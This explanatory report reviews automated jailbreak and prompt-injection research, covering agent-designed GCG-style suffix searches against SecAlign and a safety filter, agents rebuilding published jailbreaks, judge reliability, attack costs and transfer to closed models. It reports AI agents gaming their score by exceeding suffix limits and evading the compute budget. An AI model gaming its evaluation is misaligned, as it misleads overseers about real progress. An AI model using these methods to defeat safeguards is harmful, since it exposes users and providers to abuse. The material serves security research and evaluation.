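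The best agent-designed method succeeded every time. The best earlier automated method succeeded 82 percent of the time in the revised version of *Claudini*, up from 56 percent in the March version. The agent designed its best method in the random-token experiments, so it had never worked on SecAlign or on prompt injection.

Only the search program carried over from one model to another. It built a new suffix for every document, with full access to SecAlign's weights, so this was not a transfer attack.

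The test was also easier than a real attack because the program fed token numbers directly to the model, whereas an outside attacker can usually send only text. Splitting that text into tokens again may produce different tokens, and the suffix may stop working. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The 100 percent figure shows that SecAlign's training doesn't withstand a strong white-box search, but the rate for suffixes sent as text could be lower.

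### Mostly old ideas in new combinations

Panfilov and colleagues traced how each method developed from earlier ones. The most important step in the random-token experiments combined ADC with a technique from I-GCG. ADC is a continuous relaxation that gradually pushes each blend of tokens towards a single token. The I-GCG technique reduces the gradient that flows through certain parts of the model. By its sixth experiment, the agent had beaten the best loss Optuna found in any of its trials. Most of the later versions only changed settings.

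Something similar happened with the safety filter. The agent tried two published refinements of GCG separately, and each brought the loss to about 4.2. One smooths the gradient over successive steps, and the other changes how the program scores possible token substitutions. The agent then combined them and adjusted the settings, which reduced the loss to 1.8. Changing how much randomness the program used, along with more tuning, brought it to 1.2.

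A few of the agent's ideas seem to have been new. One program changes more than one token at a time for most of the search, then changes single tokens near the end. Another combines several promising substitutions and tests how many of them to keep. Panfilov and colleagues wrote in March that they had seen no fundamental novelty, although their revised abstract says that agents can discover "novel algorithms". The two statements differ mostly in what they count as novel, which would matter little to an attacker if the program works.

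Panfilov and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on what agents can do. In their loop, the agent must run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher could stop halfway, examine a failure and develop an intuition for what went wrong. A more flexible loop might therefore produce more original methods, but they have not shown that it would.

### Different agents, and the value of the library

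The revised experiments also used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and two models from Chinese companies, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. Kimi combined ADC with the technique from I-GCG, as Claude had. The two programs differ only in three settings and in whether they add or average the loss across parallel searches, which has the same effect as changing one of those settings.

Two agents from different companies found the same answer, which suggests that their success depended largely on the library. It already contained both ingredients in working code, with scores that showed which methods were promising. The result also means that Claude isn't the only model that can improve attacks. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so its developer couldn't stop someone from running a private copy for this purpose.

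Panfilov and colleagues tested the library's value by giving agents only GCG to start from. The best loss was 2.12, compared with the 0.12 that Claude Opus 4.6 reached with the full library. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 12 and 89 percent per target token. The agents didn't rediscover what a few years of published research would have given them, but they still improved GCG considerably, judging by its loss of 7.62 on held-out Qwen targets, though losses on training targets tend to be lower.

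Some of the gap may reflect how much work the agents did. GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens in its run with the library, spending about 19 minutes on each experiment, compared with 154 million tokens and about 4.5 minutes per experiment in its run with only GCG. Panfilov and colleagues set no token limit, so the agents with only GCG could have done more work, but they may have run out of promising ideas sooner.

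### What people still did

Once the loop was running, the agent chose its own ideas, wrote its own code and interpreted its own results. In that narrow sense it worked without a human. But people made many decisions before and during the runs:

- They collected the 33 methods, put them into a common format and removed the parts that didn't suit the task.
- They chose the target text, the score, the suffix length and the computing budget.
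- They switched the agent to a different target model when its progress stalled.
- They barred one shortcut and rewound a contaminated run.
- They kept the test requests away from the agent and decided which versions were legitimate improvements.

Preparing the library probably took the most specialist knowledge, and the GCG-only runs show how much the library mattered. But nobody has to prepare it again, because Panfilov and colleagues released it along with the agent's methods and the evaluation code. Claudini is therefore weak evidence that an agent could have done the whole project alone, but much better evidence that a newcomer could now use the released code to repeat the agent's part.

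The remaining work is harder to hand over, because it consists largely of noticing when something has gone wrong.

### Agents also gamed the score

In its first run against the safety filter, Claude made real progress for about 95 versions and then began to cheat. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points, and started new searches from suffixes optimized in earlier ones. This last trick evaded the computing budget, which didn't count the computation used in the earlier searches. The loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the apparent gains did not carry over to the held-out requests.

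About half of the 189 versions in that run belong to these later branches. The loss alone would have suggested that the agent made its biggest advances during this period. The held-out tests exposed the problem, which is why it mattered that the agent couldn't see them.

Starting from an old suffix is cheating in a comparison of search programs, but it would be sensible for a criminal who just wanted a working attack. In the experiment, though, it didn't help with new requests. An attacker without held-out tests might spend days improving a score that no longer measured anything useful.

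This behaviour is common in other kinds of coding work. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) studied coding agents that could see a public evaluation score, and found exploitation rates of 61 percent for agents using GPT models and 27 percent for those using Claude models. The agents most often copied the answers used for scoring or trained on them. GPT-5.4 did the labelling, so the exact rates depend on its judgement, but agents using both model families gamed the score.

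### How much computing time an attack needs

Each attack on a held-out request to the safety filter had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The time this takes depends on how fast a graphics processor (GPU) runs in practice. An Nvidia A100 has a theoretical peak of about 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in AI work. Assuming it sustains 100 trillion, or about a third of the peak, the calculation is:

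3 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes.

The same assumption gives these times for the other attacks:

| Attack | Budget in FLOPs | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, or SecAlign-8B | 10¹⁷ | 17 minutes |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 50 minutes |
| SecAlign-70B | 10¹⁸ | 2.8 hours |

All 40 requests to the safety filter would take about 33 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, each attempt would cost about $1.70. At an attack success rate of 80 percent, each success would cost a little over $2.

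These figures are rough. At half the speed, the time and cost would double. Panfilov and colleagues ran the final tests on newer B200 GPUs, with the models compressed to four bits per weight, so their actual times may have been quite different. They also estimated FLOPs from the number of parameters. GPT-OSS uses only some of its parameters for each token, so if they counted all of them, they overestimated the computation.

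Developing a new method costs more than using one. Each agent had five A100s, and 100 experiments at GPT-5.5's average of 19 minutes would take about 32 hours, or roughly 160 GPU-hours. That would cost $320 at the same assumed price. The subscriptions cost $200 for Claude Code, $100 for Codex and $20 for the service that ran Kimi. A determined individual could afford this but would still need some skill to find five A100s and set up the software.

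### Other researchers have started to use the loop

*Heads of Security* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside replication. It proposes a defence against prompt injection and tests it by running the Claudini loop with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The loop started with methods from the Claudini library, including the one Kimi had designed, which became the basis of the attack that succeeded. An agent run by one research group had therefore built on the work of an agent run by another, as autoresearch is meant to allow.

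*Heads of Security* also avoided two weaknesses of the original SecAlign test. It turned each suffix back into text before trying it, so an attack failed if it depended on a token sequence that the tokenizer would never produce from text. It ranked the search programs mainly by how often the model carried out the attacker's command, and used the loss only to separate attempts that never succeeded. The study also kept 100 test cases hidden from the agent and used them once, after choosing the final attack.

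This shows that other people can use the released code against a new defence. It doesn't independently confirm the 80 or 100 percent in *Claudini*, because the agent, target and test were all different. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) takes autoresearch further from its original setting by using it to attack agents that companies already have in production.

Agents can also help with defence. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a way to mark text so that a model won't treat it as an instruction. GCG defeated the main version of this defence in 36 of 50 cases. Claude Fable 5.1 suggested training the defence against a continuous attacker, which isn't limited to real tokens. GCG defeated the version trained this way in only 7 cases. In a repeat with fewer steps, GCG's success rate fell from 58 to 14 percent. But the test used ordinary GCG. Claudini's best methods are much stronger on most models,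 so the defence might do considerably worse against them.

### Is the potential for misuse limited?

Panfilov and colleagues maintain that their work is not a major advance for attackers, and their results offer some support. The agent mostly rearranged published techniques, the best earlier methods already got past the safety filter on nearly half the requests, and the attacks need access to the target's weights. Che and colleagues showed that anyone with access to an open-weight chatbot can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so an attacker with that access has little need for a better suffix.

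Attackers don't need a better method to beat weak filters either. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used plain GCG against an open-weight classifier that detects harmful text. With only 50 steps and 32 candidates per step, GCG found suffixes that reversed the classifier's verdict in 21 of 30 cases it had judged confidently and correctly. The harmful text itself was unchanged. An attacker facing that classifier would gain little from Claudini because GCG, which dates from 2023, already works.

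The argument is less convincing for stronger filters. Going from 19 successes to 32 on the same 40 requests is a useful gain for an attacker, even if it comes from familiar techniques. A company may run GPT-OSS-Safeguard on its own servers to protect a chatbot whose weights are secret. An attacker can download the same filter, use its weights to build a suffix, and send that suffix to the company's chatbot. The suffix might still fail because each company writes its own policy for the filter to read, and Panfilov and colleagues didn't test what happens when the attacker doesn't know that policy.

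Their reassurance also applies better to the methods they released than to the loop that produced them. Anyone can run the loop again with a stronger model and a larger library, as happened within months in the *Heads of Security* experiment. Panfilov and colleagues argue that a new defence isn't credible unless it survives attacks from autoresearch. That standard makes sense only if they expect such attacks to be strong and easy to produce.

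## Can a published attack be rebuilt from its paper, and does that make it more dangerous?

The Claudini agents started with working code that people had already written for 33 published attacks. Someone who reads about a new jailbreak usually has only the paper and perhaps a link to its code. Running that code on the same model should be easy and give roughly the published success rate. Writing new code from the paper is harder, and even a perfect version may do badly on a different model, because that model may not have the weakness the attack exploits.

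In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks, compared each copy's results with the published ones, and ran all the copies against ten models. The agents did well with attacks that consist mostly of cleverly worded prompts. We can learn much less about white-box attacks from this study, because none of the 30 attacks uses gradients.

### How the agents rebuild an attack

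Fang and colleagues divide the work among three agents, each running a different company's model:

1. The planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification. This lists the steps of the attack, the default settings and the exact wording of any prompt templates. If there is usable official code, the planner reads that too.
2. The coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes the program, tests it briefly and fixes it until it runs.
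3. The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the specification line by line and sends back a list of faults. It never runs the program.

The coder and auditor repeat their steps until the auditor finds nothing missing or altered, or until they reach a set number of rounds. A shared library handles routine tasks such as sending prompts to models and keeping logs, so the coder writes only the code specific to the attack. Rebuilding an attack took 28.2 minutes on average, with a range of 3 to 96 minutes.

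Fang and colleagues then ran each copy under the conditions in its paper, with the same target model, the same set of requests and, where feasible, the same judge. If a copy's attack success rate (ASR) was more than 10 points below the published one, another agent got one chance to find the cause and fix it.

The planner is the role where a strong model matters most. When Kimi K2.5 replaced Gemini as planner, the success rate of a complicated attack called GTA fell from 100 to 46 percent. Removing the planner lowered it only to 94 percent, so a bad plan was much worse than none. On a simpler attack, Kimi did as well as Gemini as planner. Removing the auditor lowered the success rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the attack.

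### How a mean gap of 0.26 points can hide errors of 20

The 30 published success rates average 84.0 percent, and the copies average 84.3. The mean gap is therefore only +0.26 percentage points. Four of the attacks show why this is less impressive than it sounds:

| Attack | Published ASR | Copy's ASR | Gap | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 | 20.0 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 | 16.0 |
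| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 | 11.8 |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 96.0% | +8.9 | 8.9 |
| Average | | | +0.3 | 14.2 |

Each of these four copies differed from its published rate by at least 8.9 points, but the average gap is almost zero because some scored above the published rate and others below it.

Across all 30 attacks, the gaps range from −16 to +20 points. Fang and colleagues report that their average size, ignoring the sign, is 5.7 points. Three of the printed gaps don't match the success rates beside them. Correcting those raises the average size to 5.9 points and leaves the mean gap, with signs included, at +0.26. Eighteen copies came within 5 points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than 10.

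Chance probably explains many of the smaller gaps. If an attack truly works 80 percent of the time and two teams each test it on 50 different requests, their measured rates would differ by about 6 points on average, even if they ran identical programs. An average error of 5.7 points is therefore quite good, but too coarse to distinguish a perfect copy from a slightly defective one.

The procedure also favours high scores. Six attacks got the extra repair attempt, which improved their mean gap from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the mean across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points; without the repairs, it would have been about −1.5. Copies that beat the published rate got no such scrutiny. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point gain for SATA-MLM partly to more reliable retries. That change would help an attacker, but it makes the copy an improved version of the attack rather than a reproduction.

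There is some direct evidence that the copies work the same way as the originals. Fang and colleagues manually compared four copies with the official code and found small changes to default settings and some unneeded fallback code, but no change to the attacks themselves. They also ran the original and the copy of another attack on the same three requests, and both succeeded on the same two.

### What the agents lose without the code

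The agents could consult official code for 22 of the 30 attacks, and these copies beat the published rates by 2.0 points on average. The agents rebuilt the other eight from the text alone, and those copies fell short by about 4.5 points. That shortfall is small, but the two groups contain different attacks, so the lack of code may not explain the difference between them.

Fang and colleagues made a better comparison by having the agents rebuild five attacks that had official code, once using the code and once without it. The average success rate was 86.3 percent with the code and 66.5 percent without it, compared with 77.0 percent in the original papers. Without the code, the success rates of EquaCode and another simple attack fell by only about 5 points, while SATA-MLM's fell by 34.8 and GTA's by 48.6. Simple attacks are mostly a prompt template, which the planner can copy from the paper.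 Complicated ones depend on details that papers often skip, such as how the program handles retries and what format it requires for the answer.

The true average benefit of having code is probably less than 20 points, since Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks because they had gained the most in the main experiment.

Fang and colleagues considered only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, another standard set of harmful requests. An attack tested only on private requests may be harder to rebuild and would certainly be harder to check. All 30 results also describe copies that ended up working. Any failed attempts would be missing from the averages, so the averages don't show how likely the agents are to succeed on a new paper.

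### Gradient attacks can fail quietly

Twenty-nine of the 30 attacks targeted OpenAI's GPT models, and the other targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders cannot compute gradients for any of these models. Fang and colleagues say they studied only black-box and gray-box attacks, and that white-box attacks would need new connections between their library and the target model.

Agents can probably write the code for a gradient attack. The Claudini agents wrote many working search programs of their own, and coding a published one should be no harder. It is less certain that agents would notice if the program ran without errors but performed worse than it should.

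Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, show how easily this can happen. They ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B in several setups, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen. The first row is the baseline, and each other row changes one thing about it.

| Version of the test | ASR |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended prompt format, strict filter on tokens | 77% |
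| Default prompt format from a popular software library | 85% |
| Token filter from a widely used version of GCG | 78% |
| Suffix may include characters outside basic English text | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8 bits per weight | 71% |
| No system message (the developer's standing instructions) | 47% |

The smaller differences could be chance, but dropping the system message cost 30 points. A paper that leaves out even one of these choices hasn't fully described its experiment. (All the rates are on the high side because Beyer and colleagues counted a request as broken if any suffix along the way succeeded.)

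Errors in white space are even harder to see. A model's chat format requires spaces at particular places around its markers. If the target text in the token-forcing loss is off by one space, part of the search is wasted on forcing that space. This mistake cut GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 28 points. The program raises no error, and the spaces often vanish when the tokens are turned back into text. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the model's output with the target token by token. An auditor that only reads code, like the one in *Jailbreak Foundry*, might well miss the mistake.

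Attack programs can also find token sequences that nobody could type, which was a possible weakness of the Claudini test on SecAlign. Several programs check for this, but they check the suffix on its own, so they miss cases where the end of the request and the start of the suffix merge into a single token. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox built to avoid such bugs, examined 3,000 GCG runs and found that 94 percent of the runs contained impossible candidates that older filters had missed. These made up about 2 percent of all candidates, but up to 15 percent in some cases. Correcting this and other token errors raised GCG's success by up to 28 percent. This gain and the 28-point loss from white space both come from a Munich research group that tested GCG on Llama-2-7B, so they may be largely the same finding.

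Such bugs can make a defence look far stronger than it is. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) re-ran GCG against the defences StruQ and SecAlign, using the same number of steps as the original papers.

| Defence and model | GCG's success in the original paper | GCG's success when re-run |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 4% | 42% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 15% | 88% |
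| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 0% | 6% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 1% | 18% |

The original code computed the loss with one prompt template and tested the suffix with another, so GCG was optimizing the suffix for a slightly different prompt from the one used in the test. These tests involved prompt injection, but the same mistake would weaken a jailbreak. Anyone who re-ran the official code would have got the same low figures and concluded that the result was reproducible.

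### Many published rates shrink on a second look

Bugs in attack code tend to make attacks look weaker, but lenient judges make them look stronger and have probably had a larger effect in papers that propose new jailbreaks.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a 2023 paper's claim that translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 for 43 percent of requests. The earlier paper's main example seemed to show GPT-4 beginning to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, they found the full answers mostly vague or incoherent, with nothing usable about explosives.

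They then had people rate 1,361 responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken) and compared these people's ratings with those of automated judges. A rule that looked for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, and a GPT-4 judge overrated them by 0.21. StrongREJECT, their own judge, overrated them by only 0.01, because it scores how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused. HarmBench, another judge, did equally well.

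Souly and colleagues used StrongREJECT to score 37 jailbreaks on three models, and the scores were usually much lower than the original papers had suggested. Part of the drop comes from StrongREJECT's stricter standard. An average score of 0.4 can mean that every answer was mediocre, whereas a success rate of 40 percent means that four in ten answers passed.

Jailbreaks may also make a model's answers worse. To test this, Souly and colleagues ran the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to answer anything. Because Dolphin would answer without a jailbreak, any change in its answers had to come from the wording of the attack. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. Apparently, a model has more trouble giving a good answer when it also has to decode a strange prompt.

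Two years later, the translation attack failed again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried it in four languages on three small open-weight models. It had the highest success rate of the eight attacks they tested, 96.0 percent, under a refusal-phrase rule, but the lowest, 2.7 percent, under a Qwen3 judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. They checked 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

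GCG also lost much of its apparent success. The table shows how many of the 50 requests succeeded with GCG and with no attack.

| Model | Attack | Refusal-phrase rule | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 8% | 0% | 0% |
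| Qwen3-8B | GCG | 74% | 24% | 28% |

According to the Qwen3 judge, GCG got Vicuna to comply with only five more requests than asking plainly did. This doesn't prove that Zou and colleagues were wrong to report near-total success on Vicuna in 2023, because Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps, half the default, and didn't check their judge against human ratings.

They also sent Llama 2 each unmodified request 100 times. The Qwen3 judge rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests, compared with 18 percent for GCG with a single response per request. One of the researchers read the answers and, without fixed criteria, put the figure at about 42 percent instead of half. Repeating the request therefore did better than the gradient attack in this test, which is a good reason to give an unmodified request as many attempts as the attack it is compared with.

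A stricter judge can also miss attacks that succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* checked automated judges against human labels for 596 responses. A dedicated classifier caught 97 percent of the real successes, and about 84 percent of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models instructed to act as judges missed 35 to 94 percent of the real successes. Some of the fall from 96.0 to 2.7 percent could therefore come from the Qwen3 judge missing real successes, although the translated requests show that much of it has another cause.

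*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests correcting the reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. With the dedicated classifier, a reported 90 percent would become about 75 percent. The correction requires an accurate estimate of precision, which changes with the attack and the target model. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found they differed by up to 25 percent on particular attacks.

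### There may be no single rate to reproduce

All these differences make it hard to say what a faithful copy of GCG should achieve. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects five published success rates for GCG, all on Llama-2-7B with requests from AdvBench: 88, 68, 43, 33 and 23.7 percent. A newcomer whose version reached 40 percent couldn't tell from these figures whether they had made a serious mistake.

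Even two runs of the same program can break different requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) repeated an automated attack three times on an undefended model, changing only the random seed. The lists of broken requests had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical lists. If each run broke 50 of 100 requests, two runs would have about 40 broken requests in common. The grader's verdicts were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between repeated gradings, so most of the variation came from the attack itself.

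This matters less to an attacker than to a scientist, because an attacker can rerun the program with another seed and may succeed on a request where the attack failed the first time.

### The same copies on other models

Fang and colleagues also ran their 30 copies on ten models, with GPT-4o judging every response. The copies had an average success rate of 84 percent on the models in the original papers. Their average was 74.5 percent on GPT-4o and 71.4 percent on Qwen3-14B, but only 29.5 percent on GPT-5.1 and 9.1 percent on GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B is the larger version of the open-weight model that Tan and colleagues attacked with GCG.

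Some attacks were much more effective than these averages suggest. One succeeded 94 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and 100 percent on Qwen3-14B, but never on GPT-OSS-120B. Six other attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Half of the attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one called Mousetrap succeeded 82 percent of the time.

A reliable copy of an attack may therefore still fail on a model its inventors didn't test. But someone with copies of 30 attacks can try them all, and one may work even if the average attack doesn't. When Souly and colleagues picked the best of their 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.95 on GPT-4o and 0.96 on Llama-3.1-70B. The best single jailbreak scored 0.74 on each. Picking the highest of 37 scores also picks up some that the judge mistakenly set too high, so 0.95 and 0.96 are a little too high. Cheap rebuilding is more worrying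 because it lets someone try many attacks than because of any effect on a single attack.

### Does public code lead to more misuse?

Fang and colleagues warn that their system "may lower the barrier for misuse" because it makes known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale. They still published their code and called for responsible release. Their experiments measured how well the rebuilt attacks work, but none of the studies above tracked whether criminals started using an attack after its release.

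There is one before-and-after comparison of how well a published attack worked. JailbreakBench released the prompts from its tests, including suffixes that GCG had found. GCG's success rate had been close to half on GPT-3.5. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that its success rate on GPT models later fell to about 5 percent, "likely due to safety patches". This is weak evidence that publication caused the fall. The re-test dates from June 2024 and included no comparison with unpublished suffixes, and OpenAI may have been improving its models anyway. The fall does show that a published attack on a hosted model can quickly become much less effective.

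Software security has a long-running argument of the same kind about exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Public exploits help attackers, but they also help defenders test their systems and put pressure on vendors to fix the flaw. It would be a mistake to assume that the balance is the same for jailbreaks:

- Software vendors can usually issue a fix that each user then has to install. A company that runs its own chatbot can change it for everybody at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.
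- An exploit for a particular version of a program can often be reused on other computers running that version. A jailbreak may work on one request and fail on the next, even on the same model.
- Software exploits usually give the attacker control of somebody else's system. A person who jailbreaks a downloaded model already controls the system and gains only its answers, which may be poor.

The way researchers found the errors described above supports publishing code. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* traced the misleading results for StruQ and SecAlign to a fault in the original code. If that code had been secret, other researchers might have got different results without knowing why, and companies might have relied on defences that barely worked. Public code also lets developers test against recent attacks. Fang and colleagues say that adding a new attack to a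 test suite by hand takes weeks or months, during which the suite gives an outdated picture of a model's safety.

The case for withholding attack code, which can't be taken back once released, has become stronger because agents can now build on it. Claudini's agents did far better with a library of working attacks than with GCG alone, so each new release may help produce the next attack as well as making an existing one available.

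A common compromise is to publish the paper and withhold the code. *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that this gives very little protection when the attack is a simple prompt, since agents can rebuild it from the text in about half an hour. Withholding the code gives more protection when the attack is complicated, at least until agents get better at filling in missing details. Withholding the prompt templates would make rebuilding harder still, but it would also prevent other researchers from checking the result.

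Withholding a gradient attack's search program would hinder attackers more than withholding only the suffixes it finds, because anyone with the program and the model's weights can generate more suffixes. It might slow them down considerably, since someone rebuilding the program can make many mistakes without noticing. But GCG and many of its successors are already public, so withholding a new program now only keeps attackers from using its improvements over those methods.

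Researchers can also reduce the harm from the requests they publish. Souly and colleagues chose StrongREJECT questions that someone with internet access could write a good answer to within an hour, so publishing a model's answers would reveal nothing hard to find. This works for test questions but doesn't solve the problem of attack code.

Another option is to warn the developer privately and publish later. This makes sense for a hosted model, because the developer can use the delay to train against the attack or add a filter. With an open-weight model, a delay can help the developer protect the next version, but existing copies will be just as vulnerable when the code comes out.

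## Which models can a white-box attack reach?

An attacker with a working program, from a code release or an agent's copy, still needs a model to use it on. GCG can break a small downloaded model within hours, but its suffixes rarely work on Claude. The difference depends mainly on which model's weights the attacker has and who runs the target model.

| Target | What the attacker holds | Safeguards that remain |
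|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the attacker's own computer | The target's weights | Refusal training, until the attacker removes it |
| Closed model, attacked by transfer | Another model's weights and an account with the provider | Refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans |
| Closed model with stolen weights | The target's weights | Refusal training, and the cost of running a very large model |

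### Open-weight models

An open-weight model can look quite safe in a jailbreak test. OpenAI reports in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that both GPT-OSS models resist jailbreaks about as well as its closed model o4-mini. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG against gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded on only 4 percent of the AdvBench requests.

GCG tests a model's resistance to prompts, but someone who has downloaded the model can alter its activations or weights instead. A low GCG success rate is therefore poor evidence that a downloaded model will keep refusing.

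Altering the model can also take less work than searching for a suffix. A suffix often works for only one request, so the attacker has to repeat the search for the next. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG for prompt injection, and each run against a single task took about 1.5 hours on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. A change to the weights applies to every later request, and Che and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning can be enough to make one.

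An attacker may need even less expertise, because other people have already altered some models and put them online, so the attacker only has to choose one to download. One such model is Dolphin, which Souly and colleagues used because it answers anything.

### Attempts to make safeguards stick

Developers have tried to train safeguards more firmly into the weights, and some of these defences work very well against GCG. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues tested three of them on Llama-3-8B. Circuit breakers train the model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts producing harmful content. The other two, latent and continuous adversarial training, add artificial disturbances during training so that the model learns to refuse despite them.

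The table compares GCG with Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), a black-box attack that Limbach and colleagues proposed. IHO trains a second model to write attack prompts, using a judge's scores as feedback. Each attack could collect up to 512 answers per request.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | GCG | IHO |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 53% | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 62% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 55% |
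| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 57% |

IHO trained on these same 60 requests, and on 40 new ones it succeeded between 45 and 72 percent of the time against the three defences. A developer who tested only with GCG would have thought the problem nearly solved. Human checks lowered IHO's success rates, especially against circuit breakers.

*Snare* (2026) describes a defence aimed specifically at suffix searches. It uses LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, to change where a gradient-based search ends up. That may hinder someone running GCG, but an attacker with the weights can alter the model instead.

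Resisting alteration is harder, and the evidence so far, such as the results of Che and colleagues, favours the attacker. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data should work better than suppressing it afterwards, because an attacker would have to train the model on new material instead of recovering material that was only suppressed. The attacker would need to have that material, though, and someone who already has it gains less from the model.

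### What GCG achieved on closed models in 2023

GCG became famous largely because its suffixes worked on commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues built the suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight models, and tested them on five closed models with 388 harmful requests.

| Message sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
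| With the better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| With a suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| With any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures come from the last row, where a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. For Google's PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight answers per message and counted a success if any of them complied. The result is still remarkable, because the attack used no gradients from these closed models and simply asking almost never worked. The attack rarely succeeded on Claude 2, the newer of the two Claude models.

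Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, put the broader claim to a harder test. They repeated the suffix searches with the same combinations of source models, three times each, and tried the results on 13 open-weight models. They reported the change in attack success rate (ASR):

ΔASR = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it

Any negative value became zero. This removes the credit an attack would otherwise get for requests the model was willing to answer anyway.

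The suffixes worked on only some models. The average ΔASR was zero on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, all of which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization. Suffixes didn't transfer between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in either direction. But even when Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on Llama-2-13B, the average ΔASR was only 4 points, so some of these failures weren't due to transfer.

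They reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no strong conclusion from either result, because OpenAI could have patched the models or placed filters around them without telling anyone. They claim only that GCG doesn't find transferable suffixes reliably, not that none exist.

### Newer closed models

GCG suffixes still transfer very well to GPT-3.5, but much less well to the other models tested. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, transferred suffixes succeeded on the first try for 98.3 percent of requests on GPT-3.5, 12.7 percent on GPT-4o and 1.3 percent on Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated tries raised the rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 only to 15 and 2 percent. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), which refines GCG, one suffix built on Vicuna had an 82 percent success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low.

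The 98.3 percent is hard to reconcile with the June 2024 re-test, in which previously published GCG suffixes had almost stopped working on GPT models. New suffixes may still work where the old ones don't, or the two tests may have used different model versions or judges. Either way, an attack on GPT-3.5 is now mainly of historical interest.

Better use of old suffixes can improve transfer. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a generator on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on three small open-weight models. The generator writes a new suffix in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.46 seconds for the strongest earlier generator. Its suffixes succeeded for 99 percent of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45 percent on GPT-4o, more than twice the rate of the best competing method given the same number of tries. A request counted as a success if any of its sampled suffixes worked, so the 45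 percent isn't comparable with the 12.7 percent for a single try. The training suffixes came from a public dataset, so an attacker could skip the gradient search.

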